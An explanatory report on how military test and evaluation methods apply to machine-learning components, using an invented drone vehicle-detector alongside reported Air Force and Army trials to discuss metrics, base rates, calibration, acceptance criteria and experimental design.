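# Military test and evaluation of machine-learning components: which traditional methods carry over and which need replacing

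## What military testing asks, and what changes when a component is learned

Military test and evaluation establishes what equipment can do, and where it fails, before a force has to depend on it. Testers collect data in laboratories, on ranges and in exercises. Evaluators compare those data with what the equipment ought to do, and officials use the comparison to decide whether to redesign it, buy it in quantity or send it to units. Testers developed their methods on aircraft, weapons, radios and software that programmers wrote line by line. Armed forces now also buy systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. Some established test methods work unchanged on such a part, some need adjusting, and some rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

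### Kinds of test and what they judge

The United States divides military testing into developmental, operational and live-fire tests. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains all three in plain terms. Contractors and government testers both carry out developmental testing while engineers are still working on the design. They look for faults and check specifications, and the results inform the decision to begin initial production or deployment.

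Operational testing puts the finished system, or something close to it, in the hands of typical users under realistic combat conditions. Government testers run it. Each military department has its own operational test agency, which reports directly to the chief of the service and is therefore independent of the office buying the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) allows contractor staff to take part only to the extent that they would help operate or maintain the system in real missions. The initial operational test informs the decision on full-rate production for a major weapon programme and the decision to field for software.

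In live-fire testing, government testers attack a combat-ready system with the threats it is likely to meet, or fire an offensive weapon at realistic targets. They test components first, early enough for engineers to correct a weak design, and the results inform the same production and fielding decisions. Under the instruction, the threats include cyberattack and high-power microwaves as well as missiles and shells.

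At the Pentagon, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff, and in November 2025 called for less test oversight generally. The director remains the Secretary's senior adviser on both kinds of testing, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

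The tests assess a set of qualities, each officially defined in the Department of Defense's instruction. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. Because the definition is about the unit, a radio with perfect sound does badly on it if a platoon cannot set the radio up in the dark. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can put the system into field use and keep it there, which includes reliability, maintenance, training, staffing and the human interface. The operational test agency evaluates both.

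Survivability is how well the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. It covers how easily an enemy can find and engage the system, how much damage a hit does, and how quickly the crew recovers. Live-fire organisations do most of this work, and operational testers take the results into account. Survivability also includes cyber security, which testers begin to assess during development. In February 2026 the Pentagon, by then issuing documents as the Department of War, set separate rules for that early work in *DoW Manual 5000.103*.

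System safety is both a factor in suitability and the subject of a certification. The programme manager works out which certifications the system needs and when, and involves the certifying authorities in test planning. Testers supply evidence to the authorities, who decide whether to certify the system.

### Conjecture, metric, acceptance criterion

Testing any of these qualities requires a conjecture, a metric and an acceptance criterion. The conjecture is a statement about the system's behavior that a trial can support or refute. The metric is what testers measure. The acceptance criterion is the metric value, and the confidence in that value, required for the system to pass.

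A test of a conventional infantry radio illustrates the terms, using invented figures. The conjecture is that platoons can use the radio to pass spoken orders to one another at up to eight kilometres in wooded hills. The metric is the share of orders that the receiving platoon repeats back correctly after one transmission. The criterion might be a share of at least 90 per cent, shown with 80 per cent confidence.

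Testers would place radios at two, five and eight kilometres and draw a line through the results. They don't need a trial at 6.3 kilometres because signal strength over similar ground changes gradually with distance. Engineers usually know in advance where performance will drop sharply. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of two-way speech, which becomes sharply harder to use as the delay between speakers approaches 200 milliseconds. A tester who knows this takes measurements near that delay, so the radio test relies on a good deal of knowledge that isn't in its results.

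### Written rules and learned ones

Some artificial intelligence can be tested by traditional methods, with no more difficulty than other software. Expert systems, theorem provers and conventional grammar checkers follow rules that people wrote and others can read. The guidebook calls them procedural AI, and the Department of Defense regards them as "just software". If a programmer writes a rule that sends a drone home when its battery falls below 20 per cent, a tester can read the rule, try it at 19, 20 and 21 per cent, and trace any failure to a line of code.

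The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, draws a similar contrast. Engineers can readily prove that a route-planning algorithm is correct and establish its limits on time and memory. A neural network that detects targets has a different structure and different weaknesses, even if both are in the same aircraft and both are called AI.

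The hypothetical drone, which is unarmed, now has a camera and a learned component. This component is a model that processes images of the ground below and flags anything it scores as a vehicle. A human operator inspects each flag and decides whether to report it.

Its developers would most likely use supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. They would collect thousands of aerial images and label each one "vehicle" or "no vehicle". A learning algorithm would then adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and people generally can't say what any single one means.

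A model can match its training images very well and still fail on new ones, so developers divide the data. They commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent as test data, which they don't use during learning. They split the rest into training data, from which the algorithm learns, and validation data, which they use to check progress and choose settings such as the number of layers in the network. Often they divide this remaining data into, say, five parts, train on four, validate on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for validation. Once the settings are fixed, they train again on everything except the test data and score the result on the test data. Government testers hold a further, independent test dataset that the developers never see.

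### Scoring the camera

Suppose the testers show the model 10,000 images, of which 200 contain a vehicle. Each image falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it contains a vehicle and whether the model reports one. The table of counts for these categories is called a confusion matrix.

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 180 true positives (TP) | 70 false positives (FP) |
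| Model does not flag it | 20 false negatives (FN) | 9,730 true negatives (TN) |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 200 = 90 per cent. This is the share of real vehicles that the model finds. Radar engineers know it as probability of detection.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 250 = 72 per cent. This is the share of flags that are right.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 70 / 9,800, or about 0.7 per cent. This is the share of empty images that the model flags anyway.
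- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all images = 9,910 / 10,000 = 99.1 per cent.

Accuracy is the least useful of these metrics here, because a model that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack", which is almost perfectly accurate but useless.

Precision depends on how common vehicles are. If only 20 of the 10,000 images contained a vehicle, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the model would produce 18 correct flags and about 71 false ones. Precision would fall from 72 per cent to about 20 per cent, even though the model had not changed.

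Developers can trade precision against recall. If they lower the score at which the model raises a flag, it finds more vehicles but gives more false alarms. A single number such as the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can't show which balance is better. The model here has an F1 score of 0.80, and so does a second model with the two figures swapped, at 90 per cent precision and 72 per cent recall. But the second model misses 56 vehicles where the first misses 20, and it raises 16 false alarms where the first raises 70. A patrol worried about an ambush and an analyst with ten screens to watch would choose differently, so testers have to ask the users which error is worse.

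The frame from the radio carries over. A developmental conjecture might be that in daylight, from 300 to 1,000 metres above farmland, the model finds at least nine vehicles in ten with a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 per cent. The daylight, the heights and the farmland make up the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Conjectures about the wider system could look like this, again with invented figures:

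| Quality | Conjecture | Metric | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A reconnaissance team finds more vehicles in time with the model than without it | Share of vehicles the team reports within two minutes | At least 15 percentage points higher, with 90 per cent confidence |
| Suitability | The crew can keep the model running in the field | Share of flights with no model fault that costs the mission | At least 95 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence |
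| Survivability | Patterns painted to fool the model do not hide a vehicle from it | Drop in recall on painted vehicles | At most 10 percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence |
| Safety | False flags do not lead operators to report civilian vehicles as military | Share of civilian vehicles reported as military | At most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |

### Why comprehensive testing gives out

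These lines are no harder to write for the camera than for the radio, but it is harder to judge how much we can conclude from a pass. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and it gives five reasons.

A learned component's outputs are unpredictable in practice. The camera's model may return the same answer every time it receives the same pixels, but light, haze and vibration vary between sorties, so testers cannot collect the same pixels twice. A failure seen on one flight may not recur on the next.

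A closely related problem is that learned components can be sensitive to small changes in input. A slightly longer shadow can make the flag disappear. Testing the radio at three distances was enough because standard experimental design assumes that performance between two tested points is close to performance at those points, but this sensitivity undermines that assumption. The guidebook warns that when such designs are applied to learned components, they tend to overstate how predictable the system is and to miss its worst behaviour.

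The third reason is that some models are complex and opaque. If the battery rule fails, someone can find the faulty line of code, but reading the camera model's parameters won't explain why it missed a truck.

A learned component's inputs can also vary in many more dimensions. The radio tester had to consider distance, terrain and delay, but for the camera every pixel is an input. Poor performance can occur at scattered points inside the operating envelope, not only at its edges, where a tester would naturally look. According to the guidebook, in most cases no known theory would predict where the learned component's equivalent of the 200-millisecond delay lies.

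Finally, the outputs depend on the training data in ways that are hard to untangle. How the camera behaves over snow depends on which snowy images the developers happened to collect and what else those images had in common. If every snowy image with a truck also contained a road, the model may have learned to detect roads instead of trucks.

The guidebook adds that developers change these systems quickly, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists. Nobody ever tested a large conventional program on every possible input either, so the stronger concern is how well testers can infer behavior in the cases they did not try. Physics or readable code supports that inference for a radio or a battery rule, but testers have much less to go on with a learned component.

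### How far the official rules reach

The main American rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024. The manual centres on supervised learning, which its drafters thought had the most mature test procedures. It expressly excludes generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy by trial and reward. It therefore covers the camera but not a chatbot that drafts patrol orders. The drafters promised to update the manual once test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI had matured.

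The manual's scope is slightly inconsistent. It tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, but it excludes the systems that have this fault.

There is no sign that the AI manual has been revised. In July 2026, DOT&E's policy page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, still listed it among the five manuals that accompany the 2024 instruction, with no mention of a new version. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows no change to that instruction since December 2024, but it does not track the manual itself. The developmental guidebook goes slightly further than the manual, with two paragraphs on how to score reinforcement learning, but it also leaves the testing of generative AI to a later edition.

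### New testing, or more of the old

People who have studied the problem disagree about how much testing has to change. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged existing methods inefficient at showing that AI systems will perform as intended alongside people and other machines. It called for "an entirely new type of T&E" (quoted by the National Academies). Participants in a 2023 Pentagon workshop thought existing test plans could be expanded instead.

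The National Academies committee took a position between them. It found many similarities with the testing of aircraft and weapons, and held that the same principles of systems engineering apply. It also listed many major differences. Some of these, such as short development cycles and a blurred line between developmental and operational testing, come with most modern software and have little to do with learning. Continual change in the field affects only systems that keep learning or that developers keep retraining. But statistical behaviour, dependence on data and attacks on the model would be problems for the drone camera's testers from the first day.

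The National Academies committee concludes that the traditional test sequence fails for AI. In that sequence, an aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, while one that passes moves on to operational testing and, if it passes again, is fielded. The committee reasons that a fielded AI model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data and will need retraining and new tests.

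Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) divide testing into four steps in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The steps are to identify the tasks, find measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and choose test points that support conclusions across those conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that AI doesn't change the steps but does change how well the standard techniques for each one work.

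That seems right for the camera, and "entirely new" therefore looks too strong. A tester from the radio trial could write down most of the tasks and many of the outcomes. The last step is harder, for the five reasons in the guidebook. If expanding existing plans means only flying more sorties over the same farmland, it will sharpen the estimate of average recall but reveal little about the particular mix of shadow and hedge in which the camera misses a truck. The Department of Defense recommends a different sort of test for finding such failures, in which testers deliberately look for them and use each result to choose the next input.

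## Effectiveness: from model scores to mission results

Suppose the drone camera's model reaches 90 per cent recall on the government's independent test dataset. Testers then know something about the model but very little about the reconnaissance team that will use it. Operational effectiveness is a judgement about the team, whose performance also depends on the aircraft, the radio link, the operator's other tasks and whether the enemy hides vehicles under trees.

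### Four levels of test

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) tests at four levels. Model testing scores the model alone, on data. Systems integration testing checks that the model works reliably and securely inside the larger system. Human-systems integration testing checks whether the system helps people observe their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Operational testing puts the model, the larger system and its users together through representative missions against realistic adversaries. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a February briefing, gives short definitions of the levels, and CDAO (2024) announced a framework for each in May. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers also has a section on the frameworks.

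None of this would surprise the people who tested the infantry radio. They too would have tried it on a bench, then in a vehicle, then with soldiers, then on exercise. With a learned component, though, a good result at one level implies much less about the next. Here is how the drone might fare with 200 vehicles to find, in invented figures:

| Test level | What testers count | Vehicles left, out of 200 |
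|---|---|---|
| Model | Vehicles the model flags in stored images | 180 |
| Systems integration | Correct flags from the onboard version that reach the operator's screen in time | 160 |
| Human-systems integration | Correct flags that the operator confirms | 136 |
| Operational | Vehicles the team reports within two minutes on a realistic patrol | 122 |

No level loses more than 15 per cent of what reaches it, yet the team reports only 61 per cent of the vehicles.

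Running four separate tests and multiplying the shares would be cheaper, but it works only if the share at each level doesn't depend on which vehicles passed the previous level. Usually it does depend on that. A truck half hidden behind a barn gets a low score from the model, and an operator is also most likely to reject it. If testers gave the operator only clear pictures in the human-systems test, the multiplied figure would be too high.

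### Between the laboratory and the screen

The model that scored 90 per cent probably ran on a large computer. The drone has a small processor and a limited battery, so developers shrink the model before they install it. One common method stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. This reduces a model with 100 million parameters from 400 megabytes to 100, but the rounding shifts its scores a little. Most answers stay the same, and those that change tend to be close to the threshold for raising a flag. For this camera, those would often be small, dim or half-hidden vehicles. Converting the model to run on the drone's own software can have a similar effect, for example if the new software resizes images slightly differently.

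The Department of Defense's operational test manual tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression and conversion when a model moves between platforms. One method it lists, differential testing, takes little effort. Testers run the same inputs through two versions of a program and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. For the camera, they would run all 10,000 test images through the original and compressed models and examine each image on which the answers differ. Comparing only the recall figures could mislead them, because recall would stay at 90 per cent if the compressed model missed ten vehicles in shadow that the original had found, but found ten in sunlight that the original had missed.

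When two versions of ordinary software should behave identically, testers treat each disagreement as a defect to trace. A compressed model will almost always disagree with the original somewhere, so testers need to make one adjustment to the method and decide how many disagreements, and what kinds, they will accept.

The manual also says that a system will probably contain several models, each with its own training data. Suppose the drone's detector passes every image patch it flags, including false alarms, to a second model that separates trucks from buses. A developer who trained the second model only on clean pictures of trucks and buses won't know how it classifies a false alarm such as a haystack.

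Out-of-date inputs can also cause a model that works as designed to give wrong results. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a 2026 essay critical of the US Air Force, attributes a strike on a school in Iran to an AI system's use of data from before the school opened a decade ago. By the essay's account, people took part in the decision but nobody checked recent satellite images. If that is right, a model test would have been unlikely to expose the fault, because testers make sure their own data are correct.

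### How common the targets are

Precision depends on how common targets are, as the camera's scores showed. Laboratory test sets often contain a much larger share of targets than the field does, because testers need enough of them to measure recall. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a precision of about 0.95 on a balanced laboratory set, but about 0.15 in a search where one object in a hundred is a target.

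| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Targets among them | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 90 |
| False flags | 25 | 495 |
| Precision | About 95% | About 15% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | About 95% |

Nearly every flag is correct in the laboratory, but in the field the operator has to check five or six false alarms for each real target. Accuracy is still higher in the field, because far fewer of the objects there are targets.

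A flag multiplies the odds that an object is a target by recall divided by false-alarm rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 18 to 1, a precision of about 95 per cent, while odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, or about 15 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent precision in the field, where the odds start at 1 to 99, would take a multiplier of 891. At the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

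Precision, accuracy and F1 score depend on the mix of targets and non-targets, so testers should not apply laboratory values to the field. Recall and false-alarm rate can carry over because the mix does not affect them. Recall uses only targets, and false-alarm rate uses only non-targets. Testers can then calculate field precision from these two rates and an estimate of how common targets will be. That estimate belongs in the operational profile, the record of how often each condition occurs in actual use. If planners can only guess at it, testers can report precision for a range of target frequencies.

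Even recall carries over from the test set to the field only when the targets are similar in both. Suppose the detector finds 98 per cent of vehicles in the open and 60 per cent of those under trees. On a test set with four vehicles in the open for every one under trees, its recall is 90 per cent. Against an enemy who keeps seven vehicles in ten under trees, it is 71 per cent. Testers therefore need a separate recall figure for each condition, which they can weight once they know more about the enemy.

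Testers also need to express false-alarm rates in terms users recognise. If the drone's camera takes one picture a second over empty farmland, a rate of 0.7 per cent means about 25 false flags an hour. An operator can say whether 25 an hour is tolerable, which few could do from the percentage alone.

### Whether 90 per cent confidence means 90 per cent right

Many learned detectors attach a score to each answer, and the operator's screen may show it as a percentage. A model is calibrated if 90 per cent of the answers it scores at 90 per cent are right, and likewise at every other score. To check this, testers sort the answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model scores 600 answers at 90 per cent, with 480 right, and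 400 answers at 60 per cent, with 240 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

Equipment testing has little precedent for this metric. An infantry radio, for example, does not estimate the chance that a platoon heard a message correctly. The closest equipment precedent is a satellite-navigation receiver that displays its likely error, which testers can check against a surveyed point. Weather forecasting offers a better precedent, since forecasters have checked their rain probabilities in this way for decades.

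A well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish targets from other objects. In the field search, where 1 per cent of objects are targets, a model that gave every object a 1 per cent chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on how common targets are. Suppose a score of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, is exactly right on the balanced laboratory set. For the same image in the field search, the correct odds are 9 to 99, or about 8 per cent. Developers can correct for this with simple arithmetic if they know the new frequency and the objects look the same as before.

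In a 2021 test, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program became less accurate when the objects looked different. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's remarks about the program. It worked at first on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

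Both figures are therefore genuine, but they are round numbers from a general, not published test results. Military Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described only a change of sensor, angle and number of missiles. No later test of the program seems to be public.

Such a program might well have passed a calibration test that used only the first sensor. Testers therefore need to check whether a model becomes less confident when unfamiliar conditions make it less accurate. The program Simpson described would have failed that check. Testers can run the check by deliberately changing the sensor or the viewing angle and measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy again. The check matters most for military targets, because the missing views are hard to collect. Defense One pointed out that photographs of pedestrians are much easier to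 get than photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles.

### The same mission with and without the system

Testers can run realistic missions with typical users without knowing how a component works, which avoids much of this difficulty. This method carries over unchanged to learned components, as does running the same mission with and without the new equipment. SERC (2023), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, recommends side-by-side operational testing to measure what the AI adds. The National Academies committee expects users to make this comparison anyway, judging an AI capability against how the system performed before it had one.

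The drone team's 122 vehicles out of 200 are hard to interpret without a comparison. If the same team with ordinary video reports 96, the model has added 13 percentage points. That helps, but it falls short of the 15 points required by the example criterion for effectiveness. The gain is much smaller than 90 per cent recall might suggest, partly because the operator would have spotted many of the same vehicles without the model.

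For a fair comparison, each crew should fly both with and without the model, on scenarios of similar difficulty. Half the crews should fly with the model first and half without it, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. When flying without the model, crews should have their usual staff and tools. Developers should not change the model until the trial is over. The number of runs needed depends on how large a gain testers need to detect.

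The US Air Force ran such comparisons in 2025 in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second sprint, held in Las Vegas that summer, battle-management crews had to choose the best available weapon for a target they had already identified. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six industry teams and one military team watched the crews work without machine help, then built and revised software to assist them, all within two weeks. Final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance on speed, quantity and quality.

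The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, with comparable accuracy. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, but this measures output and is weak evidence of effectiveness. In one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force calculated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a batch of 6,000 would include 1,800 invalid recommendations that someone would have to find.

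Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the errors were subtle and harder for people to catch. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives one of his examples, a recommendation to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

The third sprint set the harder task of producing whole courses of action, covering routes, fuel, timing and risk. American, Canadian and British operators worked on it with seven teams' tools. The Air Force published the results in January 2026. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the service's own account, reports that the tools needed less than a minute and that the best of them produced plans that were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes,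 and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, a result that Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with the subtle errors in earlier Air Force tests.

A gap that wide probably means the tools have some advantage over unaided planners. But the 97 per cent is for the best tools and the 48 per cent is for typical human performance, and the top score among several tools usually falls when they are tested again. The figures also compare machine plans with human plans, but effectiveness depends on how a crew performs with the tool and without it. Henley does not say how many problems there were, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

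The setting was a simulation at an unclassified site. It could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced weather by hand, for example by closing an airfield or announcing a delay. Cloud over a target made the infrared weapon a bad choice in the second sprint, and the third sprint may not have tested for that fault. Nobody flew the plans, so "valid" means that the judges thought they would work.

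### Maven: modest recognition in a useful system

The Maven Smart System is software that helps the US Army sort targeting data for long-range weapons. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which relays a Bloomberg report from that February, describes a 2020 exercise by the 18th Airborne Corps. An AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

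Bloomberg also published Pentagon data on object recognition. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and did so less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These percentages do not distinguish misses from false alarms. To interpret the drop in bad weather, a tester would also need the analysts' score on the same images.

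A tester who saw only those numbers might have rejected the model and kept the analysts. The results for the whole system look very different. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that the corps matched the most efficient artillery firing in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reported in August 2024 that the time to pass a target digitally had fallen from over 12 hours to under a minute. Still, the corps's deputy commander gave the system a "C" at a conference that year, AFCEA reported.

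The Pentagon has since made Maven a programme of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a 2026 military news story from DVIDS, describes another corps using AI in an exercise that year and welcoming the decision. Public reporting of recognition scores has lagged, and Military Times was still relying on the 2024 figures in 2026.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the learned component, because a digital message saves time whether a person or a model spotted the tank. A trial could separate the two effects by having three groups run the same missions, one with the old tools, one with Maven but with its recognition models switched off, and one with the full Maven system.

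*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance". It advises programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators. Maven supports this warning, and the imaginary drone illustrates it, since its excellent model yields a mediocre gain. Model scores are still useful because running a model on ten thousand stored images costs little and can show which conditions cause trouble. A few dozen missions will rarely include enough trucks in fog to show whether fog is a problem.

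Model scores work best as an entry requirement for expensive trials, and the required score should be fairly low, since Maven would have failed a requirement for human-level recognition. Testers can also check directly how the score affects mission results by flying the same missions with two versions of the model whose recall differs by, say, 10 points. If the team's results barely change, the bottleneck is probably the radio link or the operator's workload, and developers should stop trying to improve recall.

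### A pass mark from the cost of errors

Programmes still need an acceptance criterion for the mission. The Department of Defense's operational test manual requires each test strategy to explain how the programme will derive metrics that suit its mission, beyond accuracy, precision and recall, but it leaves the method to the programme. One way is to start from the consequences of each kind of error.

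In the earlier search with 100 targets among 10,000 objects, suppose the team finds 70 targets and raises 99 false alarms without the detector. With the detector, if the team reports every flag, it finds 90 targets and raises 495 false alarms. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 30*k* + 99 without the detector and 10*k* + 495 with it. The two are equal when *k* is 19.8, so the detector is worth having if a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Commanders who can't assign a value to either error can often still judge whether the ratio is above or below 20. For a convoy worried about an ambush, a miss may be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm. A headquarters with only one spare aircraft to check reports may put the ratio at five.

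The same reasoning gives a general condition. If *π* is the share of objects that are targets, the detector lowers the total cost when:

increase in false-alarm rate < *k* × *π* / (1 − *π*) × increase in recall

With *k* at 20, one target in a hundred objects and a 20-point gain in recall, the right-hand side is about 4 percentage points. A team with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate unaided could therefore accept up to about 5 per cent with the detector. If only one object in a thousand is a target, the limit drops to about 1.4 per cent. An acceptance criterion for false alarms therefore means little unless it specifies how common targets will be.

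This calculation should use the team's rates, not the model's. If an operator inspects all 585 flags, discards nine-tenths of the false ones and wrongly discards 5 of the 90 real ones, the team ends up with 15 misses and about 50 false alarms. That beats the unaided team at any value of *k*. But at ten seconds a flag, the inspection takes more than an hour and a half, and that time should be weighed too.

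The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines the score at which the system should raise a flag. Suppose a miss is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm. If an object has probability *p* of being a target, the average harm is *pk* from ignoring it and 1 − *p* from flagging it. Flagging is therefore less harmful when *p* is above 1 / (*k* + 1), which is just under 5 per cent when *k* is 20. This rule requires calibrated scores. With a model like the one Simpson described, the scores would be far from the real probabilities and the threshold would be in the wrong place.

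Some errors don't fit on this scale. Few people would accept any exchange rate between missing a tank and reporting a civilian bus as military, so the second kind of error is better handled with a separate limit. The harm from repeated errors also doesn't always add up evenly. The fifth false alarm in an hour wastes a minute, but the fiftieth may lead the operator to stop looking at the screen. Testers can handle this by agreeing on a range for *k* with the users and checking whether the verdict changes within it. They need to agree on the range before the trial, because once the results are in, everyone can work out which value lets the system pass.

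## Coverage and sample size: how far a test result extends

A team that meets the agreed pass mark in a trial has done so on particular flights, over particular ground and in that week's weather, but its commander will send it elsewhere. Testers have two established ways to extend the result. They can vary the conditions systematically and estimate performance between the ones they tried, or they can treat the trials as a sample and use it to estimate performance on flights nobody has made. Testers of a learned component can still use both methods, but each relies on assumptions that a model that processes camera images can easily violate.

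### An experiment with named factors

Design of experiments is the standard way to choose test conditions. Suppose testers want to know how the drone camera's recall varies with its surroundings. First they choose factors, the conditions they expect to matter, and a few levels of each. Here they pick height (300 or 1,000 metres), light (midday or dusk) and background (open field or hedgerow). Then they select the runs. Three factors at two levels give eight combinations, few enough to fly them all. They fly in random order, so that a lens slowly gathering dust doesn't make whichever height came last look worse than it is. At each combination the camera passes over the same number of vehicles, and testers record the percentage it finds. With invented figures:

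| | Midday, open field | Midday, hedgerow | Dusk, open field | Dusk, hedgerow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 95 | 93 | 89 | 79 |
| 1,000 metres | 87 | 85 | 81 | 71 |

Next they fit a model. If *H* (height), *L* (light) and *B* each equal −1 at the factor's first level and +1 at its second, one equation reproduces the whole table:

recall = 85 − 4*H* − 5*L* − 3*B* − 2*LB*

Real results would scatter around the equation, and testers would usually fit a curve that cannot go above 100 per cent. The last term is an interaction. Dusk lowers the result by six points over open field but by 14 beside a hedge. Testers who started from the best case and changed one factor at a time would have measured losses of eight, six and two points, and would have predicted 79 per cent for the worst case instead of the actual 71.

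The equation also predicts recall at untested heights. At 650 metres, halfway between the two levels, *H* is zero, so recall at dusk beside a hedge should be 75 per cent. A few extra flights at 650 metres would show whether recall changes linearly with height.

All of this transfers to a learned component as long as testers can name the factors and set them. A shadow may change the camera's output on one image, but each figure in the table is an average over many vehicles, and an average can change gradually even when individual outputs change abruptly.

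*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experiment that found which factors affect how well a model spots aircraft in satellite images. The experimenters built a test set that contained every combination of interest. For each combination, they trained a new model on images that lacked it, kept the size of the training set and all other settings constant, and compared results on test images with and without the combination. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither.

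The evidence that season matters is weak. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) give a p-value of 0.0007 for the effect of landscape on recall but 0.038 for season. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the factor had no effect, and with five factors and three scores, one result near 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The null result for viewing angle also applies only to the angles in those images. The Air Force program that General Simpson described failed after the views changed from slanting to overhead and the sensor also changed.

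Testers can also use the fitted surface to choose which training images to collect next. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, vary a model's training images by season, time of day and location, and measure how well each resulting model performs. They then fit a Gaussian process to the results, a statistical model that interpolates between the measured points and is less certain farther from them. When the task was detecting aeroplanes in aerial images, images chosen this way improved the detector more than images from randomly chosen conditions did.

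### Features nobody listed

Interpolation fails when the model responds to a factor that isn't in the table. Suppose the camera's model relies partly on tyre tracks, and finds 95 per cent of vehicles with visible tracks but only 40 per cent of those without. If nine vehicles in ten left tracks during the trial, average recall was about 90 per cent. After a week of hard frost, only two in ten leave tracks, and recall drops to 51 per cent with height, light and background unchanged. The equation still predicts 90 per cent because it has no term for tracks.

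Random run order doesn't help much here. It spreads vehicles with tracks evenly over the runs, so they don't distort the estimated effect of height, but the average still depends on how many vehicles had tracks that week.

According to the slides by Lanus and colleagues, a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves had instead learned to detect snow, because its training images included too few huskies in snow. A tool that highlights the parts of an image behind an answer revealed the problem. Once testers know about a feature like snow, they can add it to the list of factors and run the experiment again. They are more likely to notice such a feature if they record more about each image than the plan requires and compare the images the classifier got wrong.

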